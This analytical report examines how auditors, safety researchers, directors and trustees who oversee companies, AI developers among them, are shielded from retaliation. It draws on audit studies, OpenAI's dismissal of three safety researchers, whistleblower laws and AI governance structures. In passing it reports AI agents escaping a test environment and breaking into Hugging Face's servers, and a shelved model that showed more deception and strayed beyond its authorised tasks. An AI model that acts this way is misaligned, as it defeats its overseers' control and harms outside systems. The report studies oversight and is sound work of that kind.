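The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, including an auditor paid nearly double the usual rate. Duflo and colleagues didn't have enough plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, auditors would have a reason to invent them.

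The payments for accuracy seem to have helped. During the first year, reported pollution in the new system fell gradually, probably because plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began, with no similar jump in the old system. But the payments began for all the plants in the new system at once, so this wasn't a randomized comparison. The number of audit firms taking part also rose from 18 to 27 that year, which could explain some of the change. Auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution than the others in the first year, so the rest of the package had some effect without the payments.

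The checks themselves may also have improved accuracy. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at plants in the old system, where the plant still hired and paid them.

Pollution is unusually easy to check, because another team can take a sample from the same pipe ten days later. A second AI evaluator could also rerun a test on the same version of a model. An evaluator's overall judgment that a model is safe to release would be much harder to score, and a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator could teach evaluators to guess what the second one will write.

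A reform of town audits in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who assigns the auditor. Mayors used to control which accountants audited their town's budget. They could rarely dismiss an auditor during the three-year term, but they could refuse a second term. From December 2012, local offices of the interior ministry drew auditors at random as the old terms ended. The reform didn't change the auditors' duties or the rules on their pay, or add repeat measurements. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used data on 5,603 towns to compare those that already had a randomly drawn auditor with those still waiting for one.

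Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9% after the new auditors arrived. Property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, mainly because towns taxed property they had previously missed. The effects were stronger where the last auditor under the old system had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. This suggests that fear of losing the job had made auditors lenient.

But random assignment probably also weakened auditors' personal ties to the towns they audited. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the improvement came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. An auditor may go easy on a neighbour even when their job is guaranteed. The study also measured towns' finances rather than the honesty of audit reports, so it is less direct evidence of softening than the Gujarat experiment. In a later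 summary, Vannutelli reports that the effects were larger when the auditor had more expertise, so choosing at random from a list of less expert auditors might achieve much less.

### What if the authority dislikes bad news?

An assigned auditor no longer has to please the company, but it may have to please whoever hands out the assignments, which could be worse. Suppose an audit firm has ten clients, each worth 4 in the units of the decision rule. A company that dismisses the firm takes away 4, but an authority that controls all ten assignments can take away 40. A 5% added risk of losing all ten would therefore raise the threshold for speaking as much as a 50% added risk of losing one.

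An authority may dislike bad news if it is also supposed to promote the industry, or if the news would expose its own earlier mistakes. Government AI testers face a similar problem, since their own government can replace them. If an authority punished auditors only for missed failures, they would also warn about companies that are probably fine, as they would under heavier liability.

Random draws and fixed formulas help because they give officials little opportunity to punish a strict auditor. The list of eligible auditors needs the same protection, or officials could remove the auditors they dislike. In Gujarat, the colleges that checked the auditors could not audit the same plants themselves, so they could not win business by discrediting the auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn, however, that the checkers might begin to collude with auditors if such a system ran for longer than two years.

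Those who lose the power to choose their auditor will also try to get it back. In the Italian region of Friuli Venezia Giulia, which has its own version of the draw, towns can choose among three drawn candidates for each post, so a mayor can still pick the mildest. In Sicily, city councils carry out the draw themselves. During budget negotiations in 2019, large towns elsewhere in Italy won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit boards. South Korea's new deferrals may be a sensible reward for good governance, but they also give companies something to lobby for.

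Assignment works better with a large pool of candidates. Italy has more than 150,000 accountants authorized to work as auditors, and even the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three organisations could evaluate a frontier AI model, the developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the one it preferred. The developer could still decide how much of the model the evaluator could see, unless the assigning authority had the power to demand access.

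## What happens to safety staff at AI companies who raise concerns?

An audit firm that loses a client still has others, but a safety researcher at an AI company has only one employer. A researcher who is dismissed can lose their salary, access to the most advanced models, and shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. R in the decision rule is therefore large. L may be small, because nobody is likely to sue a researcher for keeping quiet about a dangerous model. But many people take these jobs because they worry about the risks, and for them guilt about keeping quiet raises L.

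The evidence about safety staff comes from individual cases, and the most prominent is a dispute at OpenAI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) recounts an October 1, 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

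Korbak and Balesni worked on how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Overseers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, but only if the reasoning stays in a form people can follow. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang had led a team at the British AISI and then co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

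Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate a serious security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

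Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. In his account, quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says nobody told him what he had done wrong or put a reason in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.

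Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her, that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she reported the mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive one.

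A week after the news broke, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal oversight bodies. They deny that they were the source of a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

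The letter warns mainly about the effect on colleagues who stayed. It says that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". It asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its models monitorable, and to honour its September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

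### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says it dismissed the three after a thorough investigation for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Forlini reports in Fortune that OpenAI told the magazine it had found a pattern of misconduct.

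OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI's later conduct gives the memo some support. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to shut out independent evaluators, but in November it agreed to the embedded assessment pilot with Transluce. The pilot doesn't show whether OpenAI's relationship with METR suffered.

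Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a later Wall Street Journal report with more details. OpenAI began looking for a leak after the article about Astra was published. Astra's design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. In September, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, the company found that they had set messages in those chats to disappear.

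OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company also can't exempt safety staff from its confidentiality rules, because they know as much as anyone about the models that rivals and spies want to copy. In this case, a leak could even have harmed safety by showing competitors how to improve performance with a design that is harder to monitor.

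### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that they had dealt with outside researchers. Wang also agrees that she opened an executive's email. The claims about phone checks and disappearing messages come from press reports.

They disagree about whether the three broke any existing rule, whether they gave outsiders confidential information, and whether their views on safety influenced the decision. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't check its account. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and once they are gone, nobody can use them to establish whether the sender leaked anything.

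The researchers say they shared nothing confidential, while OpenAI says they clearly broke its policies. Both sides could be honest, because they may have understood the rules differently. Balesni removed the details he considered sensitive, but a security team might have wanted more removed. Korbak might have thought his job as METR's contact included informal technical discussion, while managers thought it covered only agreed documents.

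OpenAI's statements also don't rule out Korbak's account. OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. That wouldn't make the dismissal retaliation as defined here, because the company may have objected to the sharing and not to any adverse judgment. But it would mean that contact with an evaluator helped put a safety employee's job at risk.

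In a letter of October 29, twenty House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin reports that they wanted to know by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. These are the right questions, but a letter from members of Congress can't compel an answer. In August, The Next Web (2026) counted five letters to AI companies from members of both chambers, along with other requests and a bill, and noted that none had led to a hearing, subpoena or rule.

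### How a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues

Colleagues who can't see the evidence behind a dismissal have to guess what it means for them. Suppose an OpenAI researcher is 90% confident that the company is tolerant, meaning it never punishes people for working closely with outside evaluators. Suppose also that in any year, a tolerant company has a 5% chance of dismissing someone for a real leak in a way that looks like punishment to outsiders, while a harsh company has a 30% chance of a dismissal that looks the same. After seeing one such dismissal, the researcher should raise the probability that the company is harsh from 10% to 40%.

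So the researcher still thinks the dismissal was probably justified, but has four times as much reason to fear removal. If a harsh company would add 50 percentage points to the risk of removal after an adverse judgment and a tolerant one would add nothing, the perceived d rises from 0.05 to 0.2. With the earlier numbers for an auditor (R = 4, L = 10 and F = 1), this raises the threshold for speaking from 11% to 16%. For someone with five times as much to lose, the threshold rises from 18% to 45%.

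Vague rules make this worse. If OpenAI had said that the three sent a particular type of document to a particular person, colleagues could avoid that and carry on with everything else. Without such details, a cautious employee might stop answering an evaluator's questions altogether, and the evaluator would lose information without knowing why. The way the company investigated could have a similar effect, since even someone with nothing to hide may not want a security team to read their private messages.

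OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence. Publishing the violations could expose the secrets it was trying to protect, harm the three people's careers or invite a lawsuit. OpenAI could still reduce the fear without discussing individuals by publishing its rules for contact with outside evaluators and letting an independent party confirm that it had applied them.

### Is anyone measurably more afraid?

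The claim that OpenAI's staff are now afraid comes mainly from the three people it dismissed. They know the company well, but they are also parties to the dispute. Current employees are the obvious people to ask, but the more afraid they are, the less likely they are to say so publicly.

A petition from before the dismissals gives some idea of how freely staff spoke until then. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced AI. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". If OpenAI wanted to dismiss people for holding that view, it could have chosen from hundreds of employees. But a company can't easily dismiss 394 people at once, so signing the petition doesn't show that the same people would object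 alone. A similar petition now would be more informative, especially if far fewer OpenAI staff signed it.

Departures are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported a former colleague's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of very advanced AI had left, along with an early claim of a "chilling effect". But people also leave for better offers, and frightened employees may stay and keep quiet.

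The best available measure of whether staff are afraid to raise concerns may be the number of internal reports, which the public can't see. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier AI, requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least every quarter, so OpenAI's directors can see whether the number changed after October. A fall could mean that staff are afraid or that there was less to report, but a sharp fall just after the dismissals would be a bad sign.

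### The model that OpenAI did not release

Days before the dismissals, OpenAI acted on bad results from its own safety tests, even though doing so was very expensive. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

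This is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI punishes all adverse judgments, since the company gave up a planned release after its safety staff found a problem. But they found it through an official process meant to find such problems. The October dispute was about informal contact with outsiders, and staff could reasonably feel safe reporting a failed test but still worry about calling METR.

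Managers also had more reason to listen after the Hugging Face attack, because another incident would have been very damaging. They seem to have been less receptive before it. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the employees had identified a real weakness, although monitors built after an attack have the benefit of hindsight.

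There is no report that OpenAI punished those two employees. Being ignored may still discourage employees from raising concerns, because they have little reason to take even a small risk if they expect nothing to change.

### Other disputes, and a resignation at Anthropic

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo about security. A month later, after public criticism, OpenAI dropped contract terms that stopped former employees from criticising it, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

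In another case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". It isn't possible to tell from the timing alone whether OpenAI fired her because of her opposition.

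A former engineer at xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has sued the company for allegedly firing them after they raised safety concerns, according to a law firm's article, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. A court may eventually test this claim. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and its managers to answer questions under oath, which would reveal far more than public statements.

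The best-known critic to leave Anthropic in 2026 resigned. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to the researcher's decision. The researcher then gave dire warnings about where AI was heading, and is apparently the person CBS News calls an "Anthropic whistleblower," who later testified. Because the company didn't remove the researcher, the case is not evidence that Anthropic retaliates. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak freely, since the researcher no longer had a job there to protect.

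### Which employees the law protects

Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason is legal. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing people for certain disclosures to certain recipients, but they don't give safety staff a general right to discuss their concerns.

SB 53, the law written most directly for this situation, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report concerns with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". For most purposes, this means a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. California's general whistleblower law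 covers all employees, but only when they report suspected breaches of the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law. Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, which it strengthened in 2025. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

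| Law | Who may receive the report | Who must prove what | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague on the safety staff with power to investigate | Employee: the report probably contributed to the penalty. Company: clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Court orders and legal fees, besides damages under other California law |
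| New York labour law | A supervisor or public body | Employee: the company retaliated. Company: can defend itself by showing other grounds | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | A public body, supervisor, officer or director, and some supervisors at contractors | Employee: the company retaliated. Company: can defend itself by showing that it acted solely on other grounds | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, up to $10,000 in further damages |
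| EU directive | An internal channel or public authority, and the public in limited cases | Employee: made a report and suffered a penalty. Company: must prove justified grounds | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

The rules on proof matter a great deal because retaliation is hard to show. An employee who had to prove that the report was the company's only reason for retaliating would almost never win. In the EU, an employee doesn't have to prove the company's motive. In California, the employee has to show only that the report was one contributing factor in the company's decision, and the company must then meet a demanding standard of proof.

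Money may matter even more to AI staff. If a dismissal makes an employee forfeit shares, a court can include the shares' value in the damages, according to the law firm's article on the xAI case. A remedy limited to lost wages could leave most of R unprotected.

### Testing the rules on the October case

Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not count as protected disclosures under SB 53, because METR is not a government authority and its staff are neither Korbak's managers nor his colleagues. OpenAI's invitation to METR does not change this. The law stops a company from using a confidentiality policy to punish an employee for a qualifying report to the attorney general, but it does not stop the company from doing so if the employee makes the same report to an outside evaluator.

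The three would have a stronger case if they had raised the same concerns inside OpenAI. All probably count as safety staff, although the company might contest this for Wang, whom Forlini describes as a program manager. Balesni discussed model monitoring with executives and board members. Such a discussion would qualify only if it revealed a specific danger of the required size or a breach of the law. A general argument that the industry should keep its models monitorable might not be enough.

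If a court accepted that one of these discussions was a protected report and had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the same person anyway. The case would then centre on its undisclosed list of violations. The court could ask whether the rules were in writing, whether the three knew them, and whether other employees who made similar mistakes kept their jobs. For example, if OpenAI had only warned others who opened the wrong email, its explanation for dismissing Wang would look much weaker.

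New York's law would have a similar problem with METR, because it also protects reports to supervisors and public bodies. The Illinois law comes closer, because it covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the information. Reports to an evaluator under contract might therefore qualify, but only if they concern a suspected breach of the law or a substantial danger, not ordinary technical conversation.

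The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an evaluator, staff who reported a suspected breach of EU law to the evaluator would be protected. Without such an appointment, a private conversation with an evaluator is neither an internal report nor a report to an authority. Even with one, the directive would do little for staff who work in San Francisco under American law.

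Even a well-drafted law depends on people believing that it works. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. A representative of California's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. This is normal practice and protects the people under investigation, but it also means that an employee considering a report to the attorney general can't easily find out whether earlier reports led to anything.

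### The federal proposal

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House, would fill some of these gaps. It would cover employees and contractors in every state. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to federal regulators, Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act.

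An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make staff waive these rights or take their claims to private arbitration. But the bill doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report concerns, so it wouldn't protect conversations like Korbak's with METR. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

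## How secure are directors, trustees and officials who oversee AI safety?

Outside directors usually have less money at stake than safety researchers, because most of these directors have another job or a long career behind them. But they need their fellow directors' votes to use the board's power over managers, and can lose their seats if those colleagues turn against them.

### Directors who vote no

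China is one of the few countries where the public can see how individual directors vote. Since 2004, its listed companies have had to disclose which independent directors dissented, on what, and why. These directors have no significant business ties to the company, but managers or large shareholders often nominate them. They serve three-year terms, at most two at the same company.

In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Such dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway.

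Directors who dissented were more likely to lose their seats. Companies reappointed 44.6% of them, compared with 55.6% of other directors. Dissenters also left before the end of their term more often (10.7%, compared with 7.1%). The 11-point gap in reappointment is close to the figure for American auditors, whose risk of losing a client seems to rise by 10 percentage points when they issue a going-concern opinion.

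But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues from the same board. An average seat paid 51,643 yuan a year (about $6,840), so an 11-point lower chance of a second three-year term cost a director about 17,000 yuan on average. If the new seats paid the same and lasted a full term, the additional 0.15 seats were worth about 23,000 yuan, and the average dissenter didn't lose money.

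To check whether the dissenters had wanted to leave anyway, Jiang and his coauthors looked at directors with several seats. Dissenters gave up no more of their other seats than their colleagues did, so they weren't retiring from board work, although they may have been tired of that particular company.

The study's best evidence of chilling comes from directors who voted on the same proposal. Those in their first term, who could still hope for a second, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their last. Auditors of Italian companies and towns seem to have been more lenient for the same reason. Comparing votes on the same proposal is cleaner than most comparisons between auditors, but directors in their second term also know the company better. The researchers adjusted for a director's years of board experience in the industry, which doesn't fully measure how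 well the director knows the company.

Reputation gave directors some protection. The link between dissent and early departure was significant only among younger directors and those with no press coverage or other board seats. Better-known directors were also more willing to dissent.

Personal loyalty also matters. Ma and Khanna's *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, also a study of Chinese companies, found that dissenters tended to give mild reasons and rarely criticised managers openly. The published version reports that directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left or was within 60 days of leaving. In a 2013 summary, Khanna and Ma describe a dilemma for directors, who need a public reputation for vigilance and a private one for being friendly to the people in charge.

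Chinese boards differ from those of AI companies in how dissent affects both the company and the director. Dissent on a Chinese board almost always triggers an investigation by the securities regulator, and share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% around the announcement, so a company has a strong reason to want agreeable directors. But dissent also protects the director. When regulators punished a company, about 44% of its independent directors were also penalized, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting lowered the chance to 31%, though the result is only marginally significant. A director of an AI company who objects to a risky release gets no comparable legal benefit.

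Listed American companies must report some directors' resignations, though they don't publish directors' votes. If a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement on Form 8-K. It must also file any letter the director has written about the disagreement and let the director respond to the company's account.

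This gives a departing director a way to warn the public, but only by giving up the seat. A director who cites "other commitments" reveals nothing. The duty also doesn't arise when a board leaves a critic off its list of candidates for the next election, which is the American equivalent of the most common penalty in the Chinese data. Private companies don't have to report any of this, and OpenAI was private when most of its directors left the board in 2023.

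### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three members worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

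In October, Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had delayed the release of its chatbot. Altman complained to Toner that the criticism was harmful while American regulators were investigating OpenAI, and he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that Altman had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. In both accounts, the chief executive tried to remove one of his overseers after she criticised the company. Her criticism concerned safety, which the board existed to oversee, although a company may reasonably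 object when a director publicly praises a competitor.

Other directors were already considering whether to remove Altman, according to Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a form that would disappear, because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussion if he learned of it. He also testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

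Sutskever's testimony is unusually direct evidence that an overseer delayed an adverse judgment because of how the person in charge might react. The delay doesn't show that the judgment was right. He acknowledged that much of the memo relied on material from one other executive, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked it with everyone involved.

On November 17, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86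 billion.

Altman was back as chief executive after five days. Within a week, three of the four directors who had voted against him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, had lost their board seats, although nobody outside the board had the legal power to remove them. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed on as a member of a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

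Staff and investors could overrule OpenAI's board because the company was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft's computing power. A director at a similar company should expect the same if the staff support the chief executive, though they might not always do so. The board had given employees almost no evidence against Altman, and they might have reacted differently to a documented complaint.

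The dispute is also an imperfect test of what happens when a board objects on safety grounds. Toner said afterwards that the directors had acted to protect their ability to supervise the company, not to slow its work. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board likewise attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. It found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct hadn't required it.

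### Who can replace OpenAI's safety committee?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The three researchers dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to this committee. The restructuring of October 2025 gave the committee its present position, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed on certain conditions not to oppose the restructuring.

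Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings as an observer. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

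These rules protect the committee's powers better than they protect its members. The foundation's directors choose the committee from among themselves and choose who joins their board. The conditions don't give committee members a fixed term or limit the grounds for replacing them. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of Kolter's fellow directors at the foundation, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the chair stopped a valuable release, people who were also accountable for the company's results would therefore decide whether the chair stayed.

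That arrangement is still safer for committee members than one in which managers or shareholders could dismiss them directly. If the foundation replaced the chair soon after a blocked release, it would also risk an inquiry by the attorneys general. That risk would be a weaker deterrent if the attorneys general loosened the conditions in their agreement with OpenAI. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to modify the agreement.

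### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct say over releases and influences the company mainly by choosing directors. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic says that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, and that trustees have no financial stake in it. So a trustee has little money to lose by annoying the managers. But one-year terms give the other trustees frequent chances to drop a colleague, and the consultation lets managers make their preferences known. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, so outsiders also couldn't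 check whether trustees can remove each other mid-term.

The trustees' reputations give them some independence too. One of them is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, whose standing doesn't depend on Anthropic. If trustees resemble the Chinese directors, well-known people like him should be more willing to object. But they also have to recognise safety problems, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not one for AI safety.

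The trust's power over the board was also weaker in practice than on paper. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, loops reports, but one of those seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. An overseer can therefore lose its majority through a vacancy, without anyone being dismissed.

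The larger threat to trustees is that others could override or abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out early on that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Investors are unlikely to reach that threshold over a minor dispute, but a decision that cost all of them a great deal of money could unite them.

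Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public, proposes a different balance of power. There would be five classes of common stock, of which only one is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, sets out what each class can do:

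| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| E | Employees | A vote on certain protections |

The founders' 50.1% would not shrink if Anthropic issued more class A shares. This should protect the trust from impatient outside investors, who could no longer outvote the founders on general matters. But it makes the trust depend more on the people it oversees. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it would gain control of Anthropic only once enough founders had left.

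At OpenAI in 2023, the staff and the chief executive defeated the board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, the founders and staff would be able to prevail through a formal vote. This could be an improvement, because a vote has rules and takes place in the open, and employees who worried about safety might refuse to side with the founders. But the founders, some of whom run the company, would still have a large say over the body that checks them.

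The directors elected by the trust are better protected. Ordinarily, only the trust can remove them, so a director who opposed a release would need the trustees' support to stay on the board, rather than the managers'. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, the company will also have to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement. That rule doesn't cover trustees, because they are not directors.

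Nobody knows how these arrangements would work under pressure, because neither the trust nor OpenAI's committee is known to have blocked a major release against the managers' wishes. Cornell University professor Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sharma similarly advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target (*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, 2026).

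### Turnover at the American testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre has changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026. It began as the AI Safety Institute. According to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and remains part of the Commerce Department.

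In April, the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him within days. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, The Washington Post's sources said that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. If so, his removal was not retaliation as defined here, because he had hardly had time to judge anything. But a successor would learn from it that the job depends on political trust, and the administration could become less willing to hire people who have worked on the most advanced models.

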